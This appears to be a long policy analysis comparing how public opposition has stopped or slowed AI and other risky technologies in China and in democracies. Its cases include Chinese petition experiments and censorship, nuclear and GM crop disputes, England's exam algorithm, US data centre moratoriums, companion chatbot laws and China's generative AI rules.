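| Message | Counties that replied | Counties that replied where anyone could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 32% | 21% |
| With a hint of collective action | 42% | 32% |
| With a threat to complain | 40% | 26% |
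| With a claim of loyalty | 36% | 25% |

The hint of collective action raised the reply rate by ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about six points. The threat to complain raised it by eight. The difference between these two effects could be due to chance, and so could the effect of loyalty. Both kinds of pressure also produced more replies with details about how to apply.

The hint was very mild, and most people who commented on the wording beforehand expected it to have no effect. Counties were also more likely to answer it in public, perhaps because a public reply reaches everyone who shares the grievance. The threat to complain raised public replies by only about five percentage points, which could be chance. Chen and colleagues suspect that officials facing that threat would rather solve the problem without spreading the bad news.

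An official who replies may be protecting his career or just avoiding the trouble that a protest would cause. The experiment can't separate these motives, but neither requires sympathy for the writer. A writer who politely identified himself as a party member was no more likely to get a reply, within the margin of error, than one who mentioned no party.

A reply is also much less than a change of policy. The researchers expected the counties to do nothing beyond writing back, and that is what happened. They cite a 2013 survey of 29 provincial capitals in which about one resident in ten had made a complaint or suggestion to local government, and 55% of those said they had received help with the problem. These figures are self-reported, and every complaint was presumably small enough for a city to deal with. A request to withdraw a profitable technology would be much harder to grant.

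### Where the comparison of 36% and 22% comes from

Scanlon argues that Chinese local governments respond to grievances, citing figures that they answer 36% of local queries, compared with 22% in the United States. She credits researchers at UCLA and Hong Kong University, but the figures come from *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States* by Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu (2023), who worked at the University of Siegen, the University of Southern California and the University of Hong Kong.

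The researchers wrote to the mayor's office in more than 6,000 cities in 2017 and 2018, and counted any reply that a person sent within 90 days. They wrote as someone who wanted to open a factory, and asked where to find information about licences and fees. The letters contained no grievance, and the researchers chose the subject partly because it was not political.

German cities answered 37% of the letters, a figure that Scanlon leaves out. With Germany included, America's reply rate is unusually low, but there is no clear gap between democracies and China. Köhler and colleagues also did not find that American or German cities with higher voter turnout replied more often, so a wish to please voters doesn't seem to explain the replies in either country.

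Chinese cities were 9 percent more likely to answer a maker of construction materials than a recycling business, which fits pressure from higher officials for economic growth. A mayor who helps an investor because of that pressure may also welcome a robotaxi company. The experiment by Chen and colleagues better supports Scanlon's point about fear of protest, but it has no American counterpart, so it can't show which country responds more to a threat.

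### What the censors delete

Chinese officials can also deal with anger by preventing people from organising. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) downloaded about 3.7 million posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could reach them, and later checked which had disappeared. They analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts.

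Online discussion comes in bursts, and the researchers identified the event behind each of 87 bursts. They then compared the percentage of posts that censors removed during each burst with the percentage they removed on the same topic at other times. On average, the removal rate was 27 percentage points higher during bursts about events that could bring people together to act, but 1 point lower during bursts about government policies and 4 points lower during those about other news. Most deletions happened within a day.

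Chinese censors were no more likely to delete posts that fiercely criticised the state or its leaders than other posts. They left most discussion of rising food and electricity prices alone. But they removed many posts about children with lead poisoning in Jiangsu province, where villagers had gathered at a battery factory to demand answers. They even deleted local praise for an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported, probably because he had organised people before. Apart from posts about collective action, censors treated only pornography and criticism of censors in a similar way.

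Under this system, officials can read people's complaints, but people with the same complaint struggle to find one another. Censors may leave up a resident's post saying that a chatbot is dangerous, but they will probably delete it if he invites others to meet outside the company's office.

King and colleagues could not count posts that people were too frightened to write, or that automatic filters blocked before publication. Their data also come from before Xi Jinping took power. Controls on speech have tightened under him, so there is probably less room for criticism now.

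### Nuclear power and modified crops

Chinese public opposition had stopped or delayed risky technologies well before the Wuhan taxi drivers petitioned against robotaxis in 2024.

In August 2016, residents of Lianyungang, a port in Jiangsu, learned that a Chinese state company was considering their city for a plant to reprocess spent nuclear fuel, which it planned to build with French help. Thousands demonstrated over several days, despite police warnings. Within a week, the city government announced that it had suspended preliminary work on the site. Public anger very probably caused the decision, since the nuclear industry strongly backed the project and no obvious new safety problem had emerged.

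West Germans had fought a similar reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria for most of the 1980s. They went to court, filed hundreds of thousands of formal objections and clashed with police. The owners abandoned the project in 1989, partly because they could have the fuel reprocessed more cheaply in France. Chinese protesters got their result in days, but it applied only to their city. China later built smaller reprocessing plants in thinly populated Gansu province.

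The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 prompted both governments to act within a week. China stopped approving new reactors while it checked safety. There had been no large protest, so officials were probably responding to the danger of an accident. King and colleagues found that censors removed few posts about this decision, but far more about a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation, which had sent crowds to the shops in Zhejiang province.

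China resumed approving reactors in late 2012, but only on the coast. Plans for reactors along inland rivers remained on hold for more than a decade. People living near the proposed Pengze plant on the Yangtze had objected, and so had the government of a county across the river. Engineers and scientists also worried that inland reactors could contaminate drinking water or run short of cooling water in a drought. Public distrust was one of several reasons for the delay, and it did not stop China from building more reactors than any other country.

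Electoral pressure was much clearer in Germany. Chancellor Angela Merkel had extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010, overriding an earlier plan to close them. Days after Fukushima, she ordered the oldest ones to shut down for three months. Her party faced an election later that month in the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for almost 58 years, and lost power there to a coalition led by the Greens. In June, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The anti-nuclear movement had campaigned for decades and had a party in parliament. The exit may not have made Germans safer, since coal plants continued to supply power that reactors could have produced.

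Genetically modified crops are the best evidence of a long delay in China. Regulators certified insect-resistant rice as safe in 2009, but the government never allowed farmers to grow it commercially. Many people attacked modified food online. Their suspicion deepened in 2012, when it emerged that researchers had fed modified "golden rice" to Chinese children without properly informing the parents. Leaders were also cautious because they feared that foreign companies would dominate the country's seed supply.

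China's government began licensing genetically modified maize and soya seed for commercial planting at the end of 2023, after the leadership had made self-sufficiency in food and seeds a priority. There is little sign that public distrust of the crops had eased first. Distrust seems to have delayed the crops while leaders were undecided, but to have had much less effect once they wanted them.

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998, amid strong opposition from consumers and environmental groups. Several governments said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. The EU adopted those rules and resumed approvals in 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the EU in 2006. A 2015 law let member states ban cultivation, and most have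 used it.

These cases contradict the third premise if it means that public distrust never changes anything in China. Public distrust there can stop a project or delay a technology for years. It is most effective when it is directed at a particular site or when leaders already have doubts.

### Decisions that bind and decisions that don't

The residents of Lianyungang won an announcement from their city government. If the city changed its mind, they had no ruling to enforce and no vote to punish it with. The city could give way quickly partly because it needed nobody's consent, which also meant it could have resumed the work just as easily.

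German ministers could not revive nuclear power so freely. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, they had to ask parliament to change the law just to run the last three reactors for another three and a half months. Those reactors closed in April 2023. Public anger had led Germany to abandon nuclear power, but the constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the government owed the companies that owned the reactors some compensation. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

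Democracies can reverse their decisions, as Merkel's two reversals show, but they usually have to do so in public, where opponents can sue or campaign. This makes restrictions slower to impose, harder to lift and easier to observe. If a Chinese city quietly tells a company to put fewer driverless vehicles on the road, outsiders may never hear of it, so any count of published decisions will understate how often China slows the technology down.

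Officials in China also have more freedom to punish people who complain. They can grant a demand and still detain the organisers, as they have after many local protests, or refuse the demand and delete every mention of it. Unrest leads local governments to buy more surveillance AI. Police in democracies also break up demonstrations and arrest people, but newspapers can report this and judges can release those arrested. A Chinese worker who protests might get what he asked for and still go to prison, which helps explain why so many respondents to the list experiments were afraid to protest.

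### The end of zero-Covid

For almost three years China tried to stamp out every outbreak of Covid-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. In the spring of 2022 it confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months. Many ran short of food and complained furiously online, but the policy continued.

The Chinese government shortened quarantines on 11 November 2022, while infections were rising towards a record. On 24 November a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had slowed the rescue. Protests followed in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Some people held up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors, and a few called for Xi to resign. Police dispersed the crowds and tracked down participants. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its zero-Covid policy.

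The protests probably sped up a policy change that was already likely. Their timing suggests that they mattered, and European officials said that Xi had described the protesters to a visiting EU leader as mainly students, frustrated after three years of the pandemic. But the government had begun to loosen the rules before the protests. The virus was also spreading too fast for the old methods to contain, and local governments were running out of money for testing.

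It is harder to explain why the anger took so long to have any effect. Local officials could settle individual complaints, for example by sending food to a hungry family, but they could not lift the national policy behind those complaints because Xi had made it his own. People in many cities came to share a single demand, which is what Chinese censorship exists to prevent.

The retreat was then so abrupt that hospitals were unprepared and many of the oldest people had not had a booster. Several outside estimates put deaths over the next two months above one million. If the government had acted on the complaints from Shanghai in the spring, it would have had more than half a year to vaccinate the oldest people.

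China's national targets for AI adoption could produce a similar delay if Xi ties his own standing to them. Cities might keep settling individual disputes over taxis or dismissals while the national programme continued unchanged. The demands of workers who lost their jobs would also be harder to meet than those of the Covid protesters. Ending lockdowns helped the economy and saved the state money, whereas restraining AI would mean giving up some of the growth the leadership expects from it.

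## What public opposition has stopped in democracies

School pupils in England forced the withdrawal of an unpopular grading algorithm within four days of receiving their results, while Shanghai's residents complained about zero-Covid for months before the policy changed.

### England's exam grades

In 2020 ministers cancelled the summer's exams because of Covid and asked Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to work out grades that would keep national results close to those of earlier years. Teachers sent in a predicted grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. In larger classes Ofqual used only the ranking. Its formula took the grades that the school's pupils had earned in that subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for the new pupils' earlier exam results, and assigned them by rank.

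Suppose a school had 20 chemistry pupils, and in past years 10% of its pupils in the subject got the top grade and 5% failed. Ignoring the adjustment, the two highest-ranked pupils would get the top grade and the lowest-ranked one would fail, even if the teacher expected all 20 to pass. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be generous. This helped private schools, which have smaller classes.

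The formula used ordinary statistics, which few people would now call AI. But pupils objected that a computer had judged them by the record of a group, which is also a reason people give for distrusting AI.

On 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades, which universities use to make most of their offers, came out lower than teachers had predicted. Teenagers demonstrated outside the education ministry, campaigners prepared lawsuits, and Conservative members of parliament passed on complaints from their constituents. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, promised not to reverse the policy, but on 17 August he did, and pupils received the higher of their teachers' grades and the computed ones.

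Public anger almost certainly caused the withdrawal. A parliamentary committee had warned in July that the method might be unfair to some pupils, and the Royal Statistical Society had asked for independent statisticians to advise on it, but Ofqual went ahead. The Scottish government had dropped a similar scheme on 11 August, which also made the English one harder to defend.

The next general election could be as late as 2024, so voters had no early chance to punish the government. As in Lianyungang, the crowd had a single demand, and officials could meet it without anyone else's consent.

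### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on people's data and did not check users' ages. It also cited a recent leak that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI published clearer privacy information, let Europeans object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age.

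Italy's regulator raised the objection and used its own powers to impose the block. Public opinion seems to have had almost nothing to do with it. Parliament elects the regulator's four members for a single seven-year term, so they have little reason to please voters. Many Italians looked for ways around the block, and Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called it disproportionate. Chinese officials similarly restricted software that people were eager to use when they banned OpenClaw in banks.

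Public anger about surveillance may have contributed to the chatbot's suspension years later, though. The authority was enforcing the European Union's data protection law, which legislators negotiated while Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance were making privacy a popular cause, and that anger may have made the law stricter.

### The campaign against data centres

American opposition to data centres is much larger than either of those campaigns. Residents object mostly to rising electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution from gas generators. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*).

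Politicians in both parties have joined the opposition. Bove reported that in December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, asked for more limits. Sanders's proposal has little chance in Congress. After the November 2026 elections, Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) classified only 16% of winning candidates as supporting a ban or moratorium at any level of government.

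Local governments have gone much further. More than 300 have passed moratoriums on data centers (Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). They passed 173 in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025. ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives a higher total, perhaps partly because it includes permanent bans.

Voters also decided 47 local measures directly in 2026, as of 4 November, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

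New York became the first state to impose a moratorium in July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted new data center projects that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity. Maine's legislature had approved a moratorium earlier that year, but the governor vetoed it, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

### How much construction has stopped

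The largest totals come from Data Center Watch, a project of the company 10a Labs. It found that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and 45 worth $68 billion in the second, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The first quarter matched the whole of 2025, as Stan (2026) reported in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*. But these totals count a project's full value whether it was cancelled or only delayed, even by a few months.

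SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data centre construction, reviewed each project in areas with moratoriums. In October 2026 it expected delays to only three, which accounted for 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in those areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The delayed capacity equals about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the firm expected to open in 2027. Many of the other projects were already protected from the new rules or would not need the affected permit until after the pause ended.

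Both counts could be right, because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis left out a statewide freeze in Texas. Its figure also covers only areas with moratoriums, though councils elsewhere can still refuse individual projects after a hearing.

It is also hard to say how many of the delays would have happened without public opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports a forecast that up to half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could be late, and lists shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition. Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico, faces local opposition and a power shortage, but Davis and Olson do not report an equipment shortage there. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) traces the popular claim that half of America's 2026 capacity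 would be late or cancelled to a story about Chinese electrical parts.

### The Texas freeze

Voters' influence was easiest to see in Texas. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott called the state the "epicenter of AI development". Then rural communities began to object to new projects while he was up for re-election. In August 2026 he ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to connect to the grid. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. Some permits still got through the regulator's automated filing system, and the regulator had to suspend 17 construction approvals.

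Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause a scam and predicted that he would lift it right after the election. Abbott lost to her on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the regulator that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and permitting had resumed by 16 November, though the operator had not yet published its findings. Mesa reported that one of the first approvals went to a gas-fired power plant for a SpaceX data centre.

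The freeze had lasted eight weeks. Abbott very probably imposed it because he feared losing votes, and after the election he no longer had that reason to keep it.

Hinojosa takes office in January and wants a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections for residents. This could matter more than anything so far, because Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expect Texas to provide almost 30% of the capacity that the United States adds in 2028, and construction has yet to start on most of it. In all, 12 of the 34 governors whose victories Data Center Watch had recorded by 4 November support bans or moratoriums. They may soon abandon their promises, as Abbott did.

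Even a long freeze on new data centres would slow the growth of computing capacity in general, and would affect risky uses of AI only indirectly. Software that reads hospital scans can run on the same chips as a model that helps hackers. If computing power is scarce, companies will presumably cut the uses that earn them least, and those uses may be harmless. Companies can also build in another state or country. The totals from Data Center Watch and SemiAnalysis don't show whether any AI service failed to launch because of a delayed data centre.

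This evidence fits Sacks's complaint that public hostility gets in the way of building, although that hostility has done the industry little harm so far. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that worried voters keep dangerous AI out of use.

### Chatbots and children

The campaign over companion chatbots, which play a friend, romantic partner or fictional character, did restrict a risky use. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversation with a character on an app called Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app. Other families followed, and in August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

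In September 2025 several of these parents testified to the Senate. That same month the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded information from seven companies about how their chatbots affect children.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. Since January 2026 it has required companies to:

- have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide;
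- tell people that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break;
- take measures to keep sexually explicit material from those minors.

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York has a narrower law, which took effect in November 2025.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept children away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and Newsom said it might amount to a total ban on children using such products.

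Character.AI then went further than the California law required. On 29 October it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. A day earlier, two senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors nationwide. In January 2026 Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters.

The first objections came from a few bereaved families, who took them to the company through the courts, newspapers and Congress. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators when it explained its decision. The lawsuits might have brought about the change without wider public anger, since a large damages award can ruin a small company. Character.AI also had fairly little to lose, because under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no court decided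 whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

Regulators elsewhere have acted without a campaign of this kind. In February 2023, a year before Sewell died, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, another companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because nothing kept children from using it. The authority had read press reports about the app and tested it.

### The fight over state AI laws

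In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban could have blocked rules like California's. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Opposition to the ban was less unanimous than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Blackburn worried about protections for children and for musicians, whose industry is important in her state of Tennessee. Many governors and attorneys general of both parties wanted to keep their powers. Most voters were probably not following the matter, but these opponents could appeal to causes voters cared about.

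Republican leaders tried again that November and failed again, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December President Trump issued his executive order, which created a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. A president can't repeal a state law by himself, so he also used the order to direct his advisers to draft a ban on state AI laws for Congress.

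Trump told them not to override state laws on child safety, and to leave most state rules on data centres alone. Public campaigns have been strongest on those two subjects, which suggests that his administration thought overriding these state rules would hurt it politically.

Later proposals made more concessions to opponents. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a ban on state AI laws that would last only three years, though a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

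By the end of that month the Senate talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

Democrats then won both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that members of the new Congress want strict AI rules but would have to get them past a presidential veto. Until Congress acts, states can keep regulating AI, including through frontier-model laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but they risk being sued.

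Removing the ban in 2025 preserved the states' power to stop AI systems, though it did not itself stop any. That power matters because Congress has struggled to pass legislation.

### Worry and use have grown together

The best reason to think that distrust slows AI very little is that people keep using it. They can fear its effects on society and still find it useful for tasks like writing a letter. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to about 50% in 2025. But the share who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 34%, and OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, to about $13 billion.

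Investors don't seem frightened either. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports that companies signed $1.3 trillion of data centre leases in roughly the first nine and a half months of 2026.

The industry also spends heavily to prevent public worry from leading to new laws. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to spend on elections. It opposes candidates who favour strict state rules on AI. Most chatbots are already legal, so these donors usually get what they want if no new law passes.

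But growth in AI use can't on its own show that distrust has no effect. Use might have grown faster if people had trusted AI, and companies may have held back some of the riskiest products because they expected a public outcry.

### Products that never launch

Politicians and companies often act before anyone complains. Boise, the capital of Idaho, adopted a moratorium on very large data centres in November 2026, although no one had applied to build one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found that local and state governments were increasingly acting this way.

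Boise's moratorium counts as one in a tally of moratoriums but as zero in a tally of stopped projects. It could be preventing no data centres, if nobody wanted to build there, or several, if developers have ruled the city out. Even then, the developers may have built the same data centres in another state, which would leave the national total unchanged.

Products that opposition has stopped are even harder to count. Companies rarely announce that they have dropped an idea, and they may have several reasons for dropping one, such as cost, poor quality or fear of a lawsuit. Any explanation they do give may be unreliable, because saying they held a product back for safety makes them look responsible, and blaming regulation helps their lobbyists.

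Google's decision to hold back its early chatbots is some of the best evidence that anticipated public opposition matters. Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 but did not release it to the public. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google executives told staff that the company had to be more cautious than a start-up because mistakes could damage its reputation. Google probably had commercial reasons too, since a chatbot might have taken business from its search engine.

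Fear of embarrassment did not hold the technology back for long. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Google's chatbot, left in 2021 because they were frustrated by the company's caution, and founded Character.AI. Google released a chatbot, Bard, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. A famous company has more to fear from public anger than a start-up does, so its caution can give the start-up an opening.

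Products that companies announce and then postpone are easier to study. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves searchable pictures of the user's screen. Security researchers showed that hackers could read the stored information. Microsoft called off the general launch planned for June, made the feature optional and encrypted the data, and began a wide release in April 2025, about ten months late. If Microsoft's managers had foreseen the reaction and dropped Recall before announcing it, nobody outside the company would have known.

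EU privacy law probably delayed the launch of Google's Bard in the EU. Google opened Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023, but to people in the EU only in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information about privacy. Public opinion can't easily explain the delay, because Britons are among the people most pessimistic about AI, yet they got Bard four months before the French and Germans did.

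All this evidence makes it very likely that anticipation delays some products, but it doesn't show how many, or whether they include the most dangerous ones.

### Where campaigns succeeded

Three features seem likely to help a campaign: visible victims, a permit that the project still needs, and a single person or body that can stop the project.

| Target | Visible victims | Permit needed | Who could stop it | What stopped |
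|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam algorithm | Pupils | No | Ministers and Ofqual | Lowered grades, permanently |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Few | No | Data protection authority | The whole service, for four weeks |
| Texas data centres | Neighbours | Yes | Governor | New permits, for eight weeks |
| Character.AI's chat for minors | Families of dead teenagers | No | The company | Open-ended chat for under-18s, from November 2025 |
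| Data centres nationally | Neighbours | No national permit | Congress | Nothing |

Public opposition stopped something in every case where one body could act alone. Sanders's national moratorium needed a majority in Congress and made no progress. Visible victims mattered most in England and at Character.AI, where no permit was required. In Texas, opponents did not need a tragedy because the state could stop issuing permits. Robotaxis often need permits too, which gives their opponents a similar advantage.

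Five cases can't prove much, especially as most are well known because something stopped. The death of Adam Raine is a counterexample. His parents were as visible as Garcia, and OpenAI could have closed ChatGPT to teenagers on its own, but it introduced parental controls instead and kept them as users. Because ChatGPT is used for homework and other ordinary tasks, OpenAI and its users would have lost more by excluding teenagers. How much a company or politician would lose by giving way probably matters as much as the other three features. The loss was small for Character.AI and for Abbott, who needed to hold up permits only until the election.

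These conditions make the second premise true mainly for uses that someone can easily stop alone. Not all of the conditions depend on democracy. A Chinese mayor can often stop a local project more easily than an American mayor can. But Garcia was able to sue, speak to reporters and testify beside other parents with the same complaint. Chinese censors would make it much harder for parents there to organize.

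## What drives China's rules on generative AI

In September 2020, a magazine article about food delivery angered so many people in China that regulators changed the rules for the software involved. This is the clearest known case of public opinion shaping Chinese AI law.

### The delivery drivers

Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled about 98% of Chinese food delivery, an industry with some 6 million drivers. Their algorithms assigned orders, chose routes and set the time allowed for each trip. As the companies competed on speed, they cut the time allowed, and drivers who arrived late paid heavy fines. *Renwu*, a magazine from a state-owned publisher, described drivers who ran red lights and rode against traffic to keep up, some of whom died. Its article had more than 3 million views on the social media site Weibo within a month, as Sheehan and Du reported in *How Food Delivery Workers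 Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (2022).

The companies responded the next day by giving drivers more time. Meituan added eight minutes, and Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer, which many people saw as passing the problem on to the customer. State media joined the criticism. In July 2021 seven government bodies told the platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" for delivery times and to make sure drivers earned at least the minimum wage.

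A month later the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, news or products people see. One provision, largely unrelated to the others, required companies that schedule workers by algorithm to protect those workers' pay and rest. It became Article 20 of the final rules, which took effect in March 2022.

Public anger very probably caused that article. Advisers who had helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* story and the outcry were the reason for it, as he reports in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). The companies also changed their software. An engineering manager told him that adjusting the delivery algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan told the regulator that it now calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. The restraint was a condition placed on a system already in use. It is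 unclear whether it made the drivers' work much safer, and anecdotal reports suggest that the work is still gruelling.

The drivers had less influence than the article's readers, and police detained some drivers who tried to organise strikes. The article's timing was also lucky. The government was about to crack down on large technology companies, and would soon fine Meituan $530 million for monopolistic practices. Sheehan and Du suspect that the story might have been too inflammatory to publish a few years earlier, when officials were championing these companies. But a crackdown on monopolies alone would not have produced a rule about rest breaks.

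The other articles came mostly from the Party's own worries. By 2016 the most popular news app in China was Toutiao, which used an algorithm to show readers the kinds of stories they tended to click on. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told an interviewer that it did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily* replied that algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary, and in 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for the choice of headlines, but now they were selected by software. Public anger therefore added one article to rules that officials already wanted for a different reason.

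### Face swaps and "deep synthesis"

In February 2019 a video that put the actress Yang Mi's face on another actress in a 1994 television drama spread across the Chinese internet. Within two months, legislators proposed banning such use of people's faces. That August the app Zao, which let users put their own faces into film clips, became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Many people then worried about what the company would do with the pictures.

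In November the CAC and two other bodies issued rules requiring labels on deepfakes, realistic fake images or sounds made with AI. Sheehan thinks the rules were probably a hurried response to the outcry over Zao. A commentary on the CAC's website praised the agency for meeting the "urgent demands of the broad masses of people". The commentary is propaganda, but it shows that the regulator wanted to be seen as responding to the public.

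More detailed rules on "deep synthesis" took effect in January 2023. Tencent's research institute had proposed that term because it sounded less sinister than "deepfake". Companies had to mark synthetic content, remind users to get people's consent before editing their faces or voices, and prevent the creation of fake news. They also had to assess the security of tools that could harm "the nation's image". These rules can help both an actress who doesn't want her face in someone else's film and an official who doesn't want a fake speech by Xi Jinping.

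Tencent's wording may have worked against the company. Its report described many harmless kinds of synthetic media, and the regulator's definition was similarly broad and included text. So the rules already covered ChatGPT on paper when OpenAI released it, five days after officials signed them.

### How the 2023 rules changed between draft and final text

The CAC soon decided that chatbots needed their own rules. It published a draft in April 2023 and the final text, called interim measures, in July.

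| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | Services to the public in China, with an exemption for research and internal use |
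| Security assessment and filing | Every such service, before launch | Only services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Stop it promptly, retrain the model and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings, suspension or closure of the service, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, with no fine |
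| Political content | Output must reflect "Socialist Core Values" | Companies and users must uphold them |

The changes to the accuracy rules mattered most. A chatbot learns statistical patterns from text and can't guarantee that each sentence it writes is true. Its maker would have broken the draft rule if it got even one of 1,000 factual questions wrong. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values*, judged that the draft, read literally, would all but prohibit the technology. The final text requires only that the company make a serious effort to reduce errors.

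Dropping the fines was a minor concession. The maximum was about $14,000, a trivial sum for a company like Baidu, which owns China's main search engine. The CAC kept the power to order suspensions, which could cost Baidu far more.

Specialists and companies obtained these changes. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested amendments, while Baidu and others lobbied privately, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The CAC also had to share authority over the final text with six other bodies. The NDRC signed second, after the CAC, which in China indicates influence.

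Sheehan attributes the softening to China's leaders, who saw from ChatGPT that their companies were behind and shifted their priority from controlling AI to catching up. The CAC "quickly got the memo" and has since reportedly treated companies more as clients who need help complying. Officials stopped demanding guaranteed truthfulness but kept the requirement of political loyalty almost unchanged.

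### What makes a company file

The final rules apply their strictest procedure to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The CAC had used almost the same phrase in 2018 for forums, chat groups, livestreams and other services that let people express opinions or could move them to act together. The phrase easily covers a chatbot that anyone can ask for political news or a draft petition, but not software that checks car parts inside a factory.

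*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of China's AI regulations by three lawyers, lists the phrase as the trigger for filing under the earlier rules on both recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. The phrase closely matches what King and colleagues found censors deleting, since both concern the chance that people will act together.

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public goes through roughly these steps:

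1. It checks its training data and tests the model's answers.
2. It writes a security assessment and gives it to the local office of the CAC, along with details of the algorithm and the data.
3. Officials examine the documents and question the model themselves.
4. If they are satisfied, the CAC adds the service to its public list.

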